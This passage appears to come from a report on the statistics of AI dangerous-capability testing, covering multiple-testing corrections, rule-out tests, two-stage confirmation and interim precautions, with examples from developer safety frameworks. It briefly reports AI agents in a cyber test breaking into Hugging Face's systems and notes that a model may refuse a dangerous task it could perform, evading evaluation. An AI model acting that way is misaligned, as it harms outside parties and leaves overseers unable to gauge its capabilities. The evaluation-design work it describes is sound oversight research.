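| Prior chance that the capability is present | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 8% | 4% |
| 2% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 45% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Better sensitivity reduces missed detections but does little to improve predictive value. In the running example, raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent increases the share of alarms that are true only from 27 to 29 percent. Reducing the false-alarm probability from 5 to 1 percent instead increases that share to 65 percent.

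As models improve, the prior chance and the false-alarm probability both rise, with opposite effects on the share of alarms that are true. If the false-alarm probability goes from 5 to 12 percent and the prior chance stays at 2 percent, only 13 percent of alarms are true. If the prior chance also rises to 10 percent, 45 percent of alarms are true. Alarms can therefore become more trustworthy even as false alarms become more common, and a team that discounts new alarms because most old ones were false may be relying on an outdated prior chance.

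For OpenAI's Astra model, a starting estimate of 2 percent would have been far too low. OpenAI had been unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities before it ran further evaluations, so anyone who saw a positive result already had good reason to suspect the capability. If they had started at 50 percent, an alarm from an indicator like those in the example would have raised their estimate to 95 percent.

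Estimating the prior chance is difficult because so few models have confirmed dangerous capabilities. A developer can base the estimate on the results of earlier models, the new model's general ability and forecasts by specialists. It should write the estimate down before the test, because an estimate that draws on the test result would count the same evidence twice. If specialists disagree, the developer can do the calculation with both a low and a high figure. An alarm that is probably true even with the low figure needs less debate than one that is probably true only with the high figure.

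An alarm with a low predictive value still deserves attention. In the running example, an alarm raises the chance that the capability is present from 2 to 27 percent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2 percent. Small chances of real danger also add up, just as false alarms do. If a model has an independent 2 percent chance of having each of 12 dangerous capabilities, it has about a 22 percent chance of having at least one. A 27 percent chance justifies a closer look, through a second-stage test, before any costly and lasting action.

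For real indicators, even the direction of the error can be uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. They usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real weapons project might combine several, and there are few studies of how AI affects weapons development.

### Whether the formula applies to expert judgement

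A developer could object that none of this describes how it makes decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its assessments holistic, and Google's framework acknowledges that they often involve "some level of subjective analysis". On this view, experts weigh all the evidence together, so there are no 12 independent alarms to put into a formula, and an invented 5 percent error rate only makes the result look more precise than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the objection some support, since it says that established evaluation methods can't produce high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

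The objection is right that when experts weigh five biology tests together and reach one conclusion, the result counts as one reading. Experts can also dismiss a score that came from luck or a faulty test, so their conclusions may be considerably more accurate than any single indicator.

A panel that decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold can also be wrong. Like a test, it has a false-alarm probability and a sensitivity, and nobody appears to have measured either. If panels judge four domains and each wrongly finds a dangerous capability 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong finding is about 19 percent, assuming their errors are independent. The errors are likely to be related when the same people judge all four domains. If the panel meets only after a score crosses an alert threshold, the developer can still apply the formula to the scores to estimate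 how often the panel will meet over a harmless model.

Judgement can even create more chances for error. The FDA warns that analyses added after a trial has been planned can bring back the multiple-testing problem. Likewise, a panel with dozens of results and no agreed way of weighing them can probably find one that looks worrying or, if it is under pressure to approve a release, one that looks reassuring.

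Medicine had a similar argument half a century ago. Pocock describes a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators checked the results during the trial. Twenty-two of the 38 who answered a question about rules for stopping early had none. Pocock accepted that the decision to stop would always be subjective, because investigators also consider previous experience and evidence from other trials. But he wanted statistical evidence to be a primary factor, because otherwise nobody could know how far to trust the conclusions.

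A developer could start measuring its experts' error rate with old test results from models that have been widely used for years without showing the capability. It could remove the models' names and mix these results with new cases for the panel to judge. If the panel wrongly found the capability in 2 of 40 old cases, the best estimate of its false-alarm probability would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 17 percent. The estimate would be rough, and experts might recognise some of the models. Years without visible harm also don't prove that a capability is absent. For 12 independent decisions, the interval corresponds to a family-wise false-alarm probability of about 7 to 89 percent, but without any measurement the developer can't rule out even the ends of that range.

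## Setting alarm levels for the whole set

Several statistical procedures can reduce the running example's 46 percent chance of a false alarm in each round. They limit different errors, but all increase missed detections.

They all work with p-values. An indicator's p-value is the probability that a harmless model would score at least as high as the tested model did, so a low p-value is evidence that the capability is present. In the running example, an indicator fires at a p-value of 0.05 or less. Suppose one round gives these 12 invented p-values, sorted from lowest to highest:

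0.001, 0.0044, 0.013, 0.015, 0.020, 0.035, 0.060, 0.15, 0.28, 0.45, 0.67, 0.91

Without any correction, the six lowest set off alarms.

### Four procedures applied to one list

To apply the Bonferroni correction, the developer divides the 5 percent by the number of indicators. With 12 indicators, each fires only at a p-value at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and the list produces one alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed m × a, which is 12 × 0.42 percent, or 5 percent. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give the proof in *Dealing with multiple testing*. It also covers a model that has some of the capabilities and lacks others.

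This guarantee holds however the indicators' errors are related. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends Bonferroni as the simplest remedy for tests that share the same data, because the overlap lowers their joint error rate only a little. If the errors are independent, the slightly looser Šidák limit is enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for confidence intervals in small AI evaluations. For 12 indicators, Šidák allows 0.427 percent each and Bonferroni 0.417, so the choice hardly matters.

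Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never produces fewer alarms. The developer compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. On this list, 0.0044 falls just below 0.05/11, so a second indicator fires. The third p-value, 0.013, is well above 0.05/10, so the procedure stops. The limit can loosen after the first alarm because, if that alarm is true, only 11 indicators remain that could give a false one. If it is false, a false alarm has already occurred, and later alarms can't raise the chance of having at least one.

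Holm's procedure usually offers a modest gain over Bonferroni, but the difference can change a result. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) compares corrections on experiments that companies use to decide whether to launch a product change. Under Bonferroni, 23.1 percent of the changes passed, and under Holm about 4.5 percentage points more did. In an AI evaluation in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the largest p-value among seven candidate rules was 0.0397. That rule passed under Holm, which compares the largest p-value with the full 0.05 threshold, but failed under Bonferroni. A developer therefore needs to choose its procedure before it sees the scores.

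The Simes procedure tests only whether all 12 capabilities are absent. The developer compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/12, the second lowest with twice that, the third lowest with three times that, and so on. If any p-value is within its limit, the developer concludes that at least one capability is present. This helps when the evidence is spread over several indicators. If the two lowest p-values were both 0.006, Bonferroni and Holm would raise no alarm, but Simes would, because the second 0.006 is below its limit of 0.0083.

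However, a Simes alarm doesn't identify which capability is responsible. One critic of the Bonferroni correction complained that it leaves a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests knowing only that some results were abnormal. Frane replies that this complaint applies to a single test of the whole set, whereas Bonferroni supports a statement about each result.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same rising limits as Simes but also determines which indicators fire. The developer finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then raises an alarm for that indicator and for every one with a lower p-value. The fifth value, 0.020, is just within its limit of 0.0208, and no later value is within its limit, so five indicators fire. The third indicator is among them, even though its p-value of 0.013 slightly exceeds its limit of 0.0125.

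| Procedure | Alarms on the list | What it holds to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | Each indicator's own false-alarm probability |
| Bonferroni | 1 | The chance of at least one false alarm, however errors are related |
| Holm | 2 | The same |
| Simes | 1, for the set as a whole | The chance of an alarm when all 12 capabilities are absent |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | The average share of a round's alarms that are false |

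The last two guarantees require the indicators to be independent or positively related in certain ways.

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of false alarms per round to 5 percent, but rounds without any alarm count as zero and lower that average, so the share of all alarms that are false can exceed 5 percent. Even with Bonferroni, which is stricter, about a quarter of alarms in the running example would be false, given a 2 percent prior chance for each capability. Benjamini–Hochberg works well for a long list of leads from which specialists choose what to pursue. Bonferroni or Holm is a better match when the developer must add safeguards after a single alarm, because both limit the chance of any false alarm.

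### The price in missed detections

Suppose each indicator's scores follow a bell curve. An indicator with a 5 percent false-alarm probability fires at 1.64 standard deviations above a harmless model's average score. Its sensitivity is 90 percent if a dangerous model's average is another 1.28 standard deviations higher, which puts it 2.93 above the harmless model's average. The Bonferroni correction raises the alarm level to 2.64, only 0.29 below the dangerous model's average, and sensitivity falls to about 61 percent.

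To get back to 90 percent, the developer needs the averages to be 3.92 standard deviations apart. That distance grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so each test needs (3.92/2.93)², or about 1.8, times as many. A 20-task test would need about 36 tasks. The extra tasks won't help if the indicator is a poor proxy.

Raising the alarm level can reduce detection more on a short test, because scores come in whole tasks. On the 20-task test that fires at 10 passes, a harmless model that passes 30 percent of such tasks would still reach 12 passes about 0.5 percent of the time. That is too often, so the developer has to raise the level to 13. A dangerous model that passes 62 percent of the tasks would then set off the alarm 49 percent of the time, down from 91 percent.

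In return, the developer gets more believable alarms. With Bonferroni, the predictive value of an alarm in the running example rises from 27 to 75 percent. But a missed detection also means the developer learns of a capability late. Bova and colleagues treat this lag as one of the two main ways dangerous-capability testing fails, along with underestimating the danger. If successive rounds were independent, a capability would go unnoticed through two rounds 1 percent of the time without correction and 15 percent with Bonferroni.

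The effect is similar when a developer monitors a released model continuously. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) study an auditor who watches several streams of data and wants to detect a fault in any of them quickly. Under certain conditions, a bound on the expected waiting time for the standard test, which uses Bonferroni, grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of streams to the error allowance. With a 5 percent allowance, going from one stream to 12 makes that logarithm about 1.8 times as large.

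A developer can recover some of the lost sensitivity without writing more tasks. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* advises counting only the measurements that drive the decision. If just four of the 12 indicators can trigger action alone and the rest inform judgement, each of the four can have a false-alarm probability of 1.25 percent and a sensitivity of about 75 percent. The developer can also accept more false alarms. With a limit of 20 percent per round, shared among all 12 indicators, each can have a sensitivity of about 79 percent.

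### Dividing the allowance between domains and rounds

The Bonferroni correction allows unequal shares. Its guarantee holds as long as the separate false-alarm probabilities add up to no more than the total allowed, so a developer can give a larger share to the domains where a missed detection would do the most harm.

| Indicator | Share of the 5 percent | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 12, with equal shares | 0.42% | 61% |
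| Biological weapons | 2% | 81% |
| Cyberattacks | 1% | 73% |
| Each of the other ten | 0.2% | 52% |

Average sensitivity falls from 61 to 56 percent in this example, because the ten smaller domains lose more in total than the two large ones gain. The developer accepts that loss in order to catch the most serious danger more often. It has to set the shares before testing, because otherwise it could move the allowance away from whichever indicator was about to fire.

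Drug trials have another way of giving priority to the most important outcomes. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator (EMEA), lets a company rank its outcomes in advance and test each at the full 5 percent significance level, as long as it stops making claims at the first outcome that fails. This is a bad rule for alarms, because if biology were ranked first and its indicator raised no alarm, the developer would have to ignore a cyber alarm however strong it was.

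Repeated rounds also use up the allowance. A developer that holds each round to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm accepts up to 20 percent over four rounds. To hold the whole year to 5 percent, it must plan how much of the allowance each round may use, which statisticians call alpha spending (alpha is their symbol for the allowance). If all 48 readings get equal shares, each has a false-alarm probability of about 0.1 percent and a sensitivity of only 44 percent. A developer that expects its strongest model in the last round might instead allot 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3 percent to the four rounds. Sensitivity would then be 55 percent in the last round but 34 percent in the first, so this plan would do worse than equal shares if the strong model arrived early.

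Bonferroni's equal shares overcorrect when later tests reuse earlier data. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a researcher who tests a result after 100 observations and, if it is not significant, collects 100 more and tests all 200. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard deviations for a single test and 2.18 for this two-test plan, slightly below Bonferroni's 2.24. They point out that a first result of 2.1 is therefore significant if the researcher planned to stop there, but not if the researcher would have continued after a nonsignificant result, even though the data are the same.

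The error rate is unknown without a testing plan set in advance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, has a rule for passing or failing models but sets no maximum number of questions in advance. It acknowledges that checking the results repeatedly as questions are added would increase the rule's error rate.

Alpha spending makes most sense for repeated tests of the same model, such as successive checkpoints before a release. Spreading one allowance over different models is harder to defend, because a model released in autumn would be harder to flag just because the developer had released others in spring. A separate allowance for each release avoids this but allows more false alarms over the year.

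### When the developer has to show that a capability is absent

A rule-out test presumes that the capability is present, so the error that the developer holds to 5 percent is declaring a capability absent when the model has it (a false all-clear). A false alarm happens when the developer fails to clear a model that lacks the capability. Its probability depends on the test's power, which is the chance of clearing such a model.

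The power to clear every capability falls quickly as the set grows. If a model has none of the 12 capabilities, and the developer has a 90 percent chance of clearing each one in independent tests, it clears all 12 only 28 percent of the time (0.9^12). In the other 72 percent of rounds, it has to report that it cannot rule out at least one.

Running more attempts greatly reduces false alarms. The rows below use the earlier case of a 10 percent threshold and a harmless model that succeeds 2 percent of the time. In every row, a model that succeeds exactly 10 percent of the time has at most a 5 percent chance of a false all-clear.

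| Attempts per capability | Successes allowed | Harmless model cleared on one capability | Cleared on all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% | 4% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 76 | 3 | 93% | 44% |
| 116 | 6 | 99% | 90% |

A developer needs nearly twice as many attempts for the whole set as it would if it planned each test separately, when it might consider 61 enough because 88 percent seems acceptable.

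The developer can reduce the number of attempts by not fixing it in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version of the sequential probability ratio test, in which the developer updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this test gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average, which at best would reduce 116 attempts to about 70. The stopping limits already account for checking the evidence after every attempt.

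False all-clears don't add up across tests the way false alarms do, so each test can use the full 5 percent error rate and the joint all-clear will also have an error rate of at most 5 percent. A developer can declare a model clear of all 12 capabilities only if every test clears it. If the model has, say, the cyber capability, a false all-clear requires the cyber test to miss it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the other 11 tests show.

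Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) worked it out for buyers of goods that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric that must be strong, colourfast and fire resistant. The buyer tests each property separately at the 5 percent level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger showed that the buyer's risk of accepting bad fabric can come as close as one likes to 5 percent but cannot exceed it. The risk is highest for a fabric that just fails one standard and easily meets the others.

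EMEA doesn't ask for a correction for multiple tests when a drug has to succeed on every outcome, but it warns that the chance of wrongly failing a good drug can be as high as the sum of the chances for the separate outcomes. The company has to allow for this by planning a larger trial, and an AI developer similarly has to plan more attempts.

The calculation is different when a developer makes a separate claim about each capability. Because safeguards differ by domain, a developer may clear a model on cyberattacks, fail to clear it on biology and add only the biology safeguards, so that it relies on the cyber clearance by itself. If a model were exactly at the threshold for all 12 capabilities and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false clearance would be 46 percent, as with false alarms. To hold this chance to 5 percent, the developer has to make each test stricter.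 With a Bonferroni correction and no extra attempts, the power of each test falls from 90 to about 61 percent, and a model with none of the 12 capabilities would be cleared on all of them less than 1 percent of the time.

Kaur calculates that a developer needs 299 attempts with no harmful results to rule out a 1 percent harm rate with less than a 5 percent chance of error. To make twelve such claims with a Bonferroni correction, the developer would need 546 attempts for each. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts, which is enough for one claim on its own but too few for any of the twelve.

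Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities together. The Simes correction, applied once to a whole set of rule-out tests, could show only that at least one capability is absent, which doesn't justify releasing a model. To make a separate claim about each capability, statisticians can use Hommel's method, which applies Simes to every group of capabilities that includes it.

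Running more attempts may never be enough to rule out a very rare harm. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a harm occurs at a given rate and that it occurs half as often. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 attempts without the harm would reduce the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by less than half. A developer that insisted on ruling out such a rate by benchmark alone would get an alarm on every model. Kaur concludes that such categories of harm need other kinds of evidence.

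Even with enough attempts, a test supports a clearance only for the kind of task it includes. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find that the amount of testing needed to justify a claim about a whole family of tasks depends on how the environments differ.

### Whether to correct safety alarms at all

Drug regulators correct strictly for multiple testing when they assess claims that a medicine works, but they treat warnings of harm differently. When investigators run many tests to flag a drug's possible risks, EMEA calls correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety". A strict correction would make it easier for a company to report that it had found no harm. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats EMEA's point and adds that failing to prove a harm doesn't prove its absence.

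In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Rothman makes the general case against routine correction. He argues that correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science presumes that nature follows laws worth investigating. Correction also increases false negatives as it reduces false positives, and Rothman thinks scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

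*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the adjustment makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. This objection is especially strong for AI developers. If a developer went from 12 indicators to 24, Bonferroni would reduce the sensitivity of its biology test from 61 to 52 percent, even though neither the test nor the danger had changed. A developer could deliberately reduce its biology alarms by adding trivial indicators in other domains.

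These arguments are weaker where an alarm has binding consequences. Rothman's scientists can drop an unproductive lead, but a developer whose framework requires safeguards or a delay can't treat the alarm as a suggestion. EMEA makes this distinction, generally holding a safety measurement to the same standards as any other when a company uses it to support approval or a claim on the label. *Multiplicity*, the account of a 2013 meeting of industry statisticians, also says that researchers need to consider correction when they intend to make a formal statement about efficacy or safety.

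The universal null hypothesis is also more plausible here than in epidemiology, because many models lack every capability on the list. Correction doesn't depend on that hypothesis being true, since, as Frane notes, Bonferroni limits the chance of a false alarm even when a model has some of the capabilities.

Genetics shows what can happen without correction. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, researchers spent roughly two decades testing individual genes for links to complex diseases, and other teams could replicate few of the findings. When studies could test millions of genetic variants at once, the field adopted a Bonferroni limit of 5 in 100 million. It has largely kept to that limit, even though it misses real effects, because geneticists had too many leads to follow and had already wasted years on false ones. Pawitan and Sjölander conclude that the right policy for each field depends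 on how the harm from false positives compares with the harm from missed effects.

In the running example, with a 2 percent prior chance for each capability, Bonferroni reduces false alarms over 1,000 rounds from 588 to 49 but increases missed detections from 24 to 93. It avoids about eight false alarms for each additional miss, so it is worth using only if a missed detection is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

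If an alarm leads to a long delay, some developers may accept that exchange. But crossing one of Google's alert thresholds leads only to further assessment. In that case, a false alarm takes up some specialists' time, while a miss could mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, so the developer should leave the alarm uncorrected. The case for correction also weakens as models improve and dangerous capabilities become more likely. At a prior chance of 10 percent, Bonferroni avoids only about 1.4 false alarms for each additional miss.

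## Confirming an alarm before acting on it

Correcting the alarm levels makes every indicator harder to set off, including those that would have flagged a real danger. A developer can instead leave the levels alone and run a second test before acting. In two-stage testing, the developer screens for every capability with a test that takes few resources, and runs a more intensive test only where the screen fires. The screen should be sensitive, and the second test should be specific, meaning that it seldom fires on a harmless model.

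Suppose the developer in the running example follows each alarm with a second test of the same quality and acts only if that test fires too. If the two tests err independently, a harmless model sets off both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in a round falls from 46 percent to 1 − 0.9975^12, or about 3 percent. Sensitivity falls from 90 to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), still well above the 61 percent with the Bonferroni correction.

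The second stage adds little work. With a 2 percent prior chance for each capability, a round of 12 screens leads to an average of about 0.8 follow-up tests. Even if a follow-up test takes ten times as much work as a screen, the whole round takes about as much work as 20 screens, compared with 120 if all 12 capabilities were given the longer test.

The developer can recover the lost sensitivity by following a looser screen with a longer, stricter second test. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a screen that fires on 20 percent of harmless models catches 98 percent of dangerous ones. If the second test has twice as many tasks and a false-alarm probability of 1.25 percent, it catches 97 percent of the dangerous models that reach it. Together, the two stages keep the family-wise false-alarm probability at 3 percent and have a sensitivity of 95 percent. But at least one screen fires in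 93 percent of rounds on a harmless model, so staff have to run second tests in almost every round.

An alarm that fails confirmation still carries some information. The chance that the capability is present rises from 2 percent to 27 percent after one alarm, and to 87 percent after a second. If the second test does not raise an alarm, the chance falls to 3.7 percent, which is still nearly double the original 2 percent.

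That calculation assumes that the second test detects nine in ten dangerous models. A negative result is much weaker evidence when the test looks for a very rare harm, because even many trials without that harm barely change the odds that the model is dangerous. A reproduced harmful result is strong evidence in Kaur's analysis, so a second test of this kind can confirm an alarm but does little to show that an alarm was false.

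The developer also has to fix the number of retests in advance. If it may retest up to three times and drop the alarm after any negative result, sensitivity falls to 66 percent (0.9^4).

### When both tests share a flaw

If a model triggers the screen because its training data included the answers, a second test with the same leaked questions will trigger too. If the second test repeats every error of the first, the family-wise probability of a false alarm stays at 46 percent. Partial overlap also raises the probability. If two in five of the screen's false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, and the rest are independent noise, the family-wise probability is about 22 percent, compared with 3 percent when the tests' errors are fully independent.

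Repeating a test with new questions doesn't help if the test is a poor proxy for the dangerous capability. If the alarm came from a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, an example from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a second such test would only confirm that the model knows the answers. A human uplift trial, which measures how well people carry out a difficult task with the model's help, could give a different result.

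Even a sound second test with fresh tasks gives more false alarms than its average rate suggests, because the models that reach it are mostly the stronger ones. Suppose half the harmless models have a true pass rate of 25 percent and half have 40 percent. The earlier 20-task test, which fires at 10 passes, flags about 13 percent of them. A second test of the same design flags about 23 percent of the models flagged by the first, since nearly all of those come from the stronger half. The developer should therefore estimate the second test's false-alarm probability on harmless models that have already set off the first.

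OpenAI dealt with leaked tasks and poor proxies separately when it assessed Astra. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But both tests started from known flaws, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns the ability to find and exploit unknown ones. Specialists then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This evidence is much closer to the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement describes only these two.

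A second test is therefore more independent if its tasks are newer than the model's training data and involve more of the real activity. Using different testing software and graders who don't know the first result also helps. An outside team can help too, if it doesn't just rerun the developer's tasks. OpenAI has outside teams apply their own methods, and their work on GPT-5 included offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory experiments.

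### How developers stage their tests

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, allowed for tests of "progressive difficulty". Anthropic might start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. This saves effort but depends on dangerous models doing well on the simple test. The policy warned that a model trained to be harmless may refuse to help with a dangerous task it could perform. Such a model would do badly on the simple test and never get the thorough evaluation.

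Anthropic committed to pausing training if an evaluation fired before the next level's security measures were ready. During the pause, it would check whether the test had been too conservative. If so, it would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.

Anthropic measured its safety buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without later improvements in technique. It planned a test at every fourfold increase and aimed for the alarm to go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. A model that fell just short of triggering the alarm at one test would have grown fourfold by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for confirming the result. If that test missed the problem, the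 next would come at sixteen times the original compute, well past the level of concern. The policy also required tests every three months, which might catch the model sooner. Still, a developer that accepts lower sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms needs a buffer wide enough for a later test to catch what an earlier one missed.

Google also currently uses a two-stage scheme, in which an early-warning evaluation can lead to a closer assessment. In the second stage, Google may draw on outside evaluations and on what it learns from monitoring released models, so the later evidence can differ in kind from the first score. But the early-warning screen for cyber capabilities now rules out few models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold without reaching the capability threshold, according to Google's model card as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. It was at least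 the fourth Gemini model to do so. If a screen flags every new model, the false-alarm probability of the whole scheme equals that of the closer expert assessment.

Microsoft screens for general ability instead. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) first runs benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and a model with frontier-level results then gets a deeper assessment of specific dangers. The benchmarks are cheap to run, but they could miss a model with unusual skill in one dangerous field and modest general ability. Microsoft intends to move the screen towards more direct tests as these mature. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, also starts with low-cost evaluations.

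OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pairs automated tests with "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive or decide without one. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. A developer needs these checks because investigating only the alarms shows how many were false but not what the tests missed. In the running example, only about 0.2 percent of readings that raise no alarm miss a dangerous capability, so checking a random sample would find very few. Checking the models that came closest to triggering an alarm would probably find more.

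### Voting rules from nuclear reactors

Reactor protection systems need to avoid both unnecessary shutdowns and missed ones. Engineers commonly measure a quantity such as pressure with three or four separate sensors, and the system shuts the reactor down when at least two indicate danger. A single faulty sensor then cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one. With four sensors, operators can take one out of service for maintenance and still require two of the remaining three to agree.

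If each of n tests fires with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them fire is:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. For a two-of-three rule and a 5 percent false-alarm probability per test, the formula gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73 percent. If each test has a sensitivity of 90 percent, the same formula gives the rule a sensitivity of about 97 percent.

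| Rule for each capability | False-alarm probability | Sensitivity | At least one false alarm across 12 capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 0.25% | 81% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 97% | 8% |
| Two of four | 1.4% | 99.6% | 16% |
| Three of four | 0.05% | 95% | 0.6% |

Every rule except two-of-two has lower rates of both kinds of error than a single test, but the developer has to write and run more tests. Under the two-of-three rule, it can run two tests first and the third only if they disagree, which takes about 25 tests per round for 12 capabilities instead of 36.

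All the votes have to concern the same capability. A rule that required alarms in both cyber and biology would clear a model that was dangerous in only one of them. Three runs of one benchmark also don't amount to three votes, since they share its flaws in the way that three sensors of the same make share a design fault. (Process plants have a simpler filter for brief, flickering alarms, which "Reducing the alarms that reach people" covers.)

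### Stopping early when the evidence is clear

A second test can be sequential, like the one from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, so the developer can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

In the earlier rule-out case, a dangerous model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time and a harmless one 2 percent. The developer keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and rises as the evidence favours the harmless model. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or one fifth. The developer clears the model if the ratio reaches 20 and confirms the alarm if it falls to one tenth. However long the test runs, a dangerous model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the upper limit, and a harmless one has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching the lower.

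With these limits, 36 failures in a row clear the model, and two successes in the first 12 attempts confirm the alarm. Each success raises the number of failures needed to clear the model by about 19. Testing a harmless model takes about 53 attempts on average, compared with 76 for the fixed plan with similar performance, and clears it 94 percent of the time. Testing a dangerous model, when speed matters most, takes only about 30 on average. Some borderline models will take far more than 76. A developer that can't keep testing indefinitely should set a maximum number of attempts in advance and treat the alarm as confirmed if the test reaches it, which preserves the limit on false all-clears.

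The stopping limits are essential because repeated checks of an ordinary significance test multiply false alarms, as in Pocock's cancer trials. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect, checking the results after every 10 pupils per group. Across 100 checks, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6 percent of trials. E-processes, which allow for continuous checking, kept the rate near 2 percent. The running likelihood ratio works on the same principle.

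### Precautions while the second test runs

The main weakness of confirmation is delay. If the first alarm was true, the developer has a dangerous model throughout the second stage. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026 and announced 25 days later that the model had reached the Critical cyber level. If OpenAI had waited for the second finding before acting, it would have run a Critical model under its old controls for those 25 days.

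Bova and colleagues measure the lag before detection in units of AI progress rather than days. Their approach suggests that if training continues during confirmation, the developer may clear an early version of a model when a more capable one already exists.

A developer can reduce both risks by taking precautions that are easy to apply and reverse at the first alarm, and keeping more disruptive measures for a confirmed one. While testing continued, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and had automated monitors check its written reasoning for signs of risky activity. It could have relaxed all of these controls if further tests had cleared the model. The controls still had drawbacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow and the release might be delayed.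 People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell how much of the delay came from the alarm, because the company also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Some precautions can start even earlier. Microsoft applies baseline security to every model it screens, whatever the result. OpenAI's framework provides for work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

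In the running example, the capability is present after 27 percent of first alarms, so an interim precaution is worth taking if it does less than about a quarter of the harm it would prevent in a dangerous model. But precautions start when the screen fires, so a harmless model triggers them in 46 percent of rounds, not 3 percent. If confirmation takes three weeks and there are four rounds a year, the developer can expect about five and a half weeks of unnecessary precautions a year. With the looser screen that fires on 20 percent of harmless models, it can expect about eleven weeks, which may be too long even for a precaution that would be tolerable once.

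A developer shouldn't publish a model's weights while an alarm is unresolved, because it can postpone a launch but can't recall published weights. Sometimes the available safeguards aren't enough even as a temporary measure. For such cases, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provided that a response plan might put release or further development on hold.

Precautions should last until the second test clears the model. If they expire on a set date, a test that is unfinished by then has the same effect as a negative result. The developer can instead set a date after which an unresolved alarm counts as confirmed, which gives everyone who wants the model released a reason to finish the test.

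### Comparing the options

The table uses the running example, with a 2 percent prior chance for each capability and independent errors, and measures effort in units of one ordinary screen. If two ordinary stages shared a flaw that caused two in five false alarms, the probability of at least one confirmed false alarm across all the indicators would rise from 3 to 22 percent, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would fall from 87 to about 44 percent. A developer with money for a better second stage should therefore usually spend it on a different kind of evidence before adding more tasks of the same kind.

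| Method | Family-wise false-alarm probability per round | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Testing effort per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46% | 90% | 27% | 12 |
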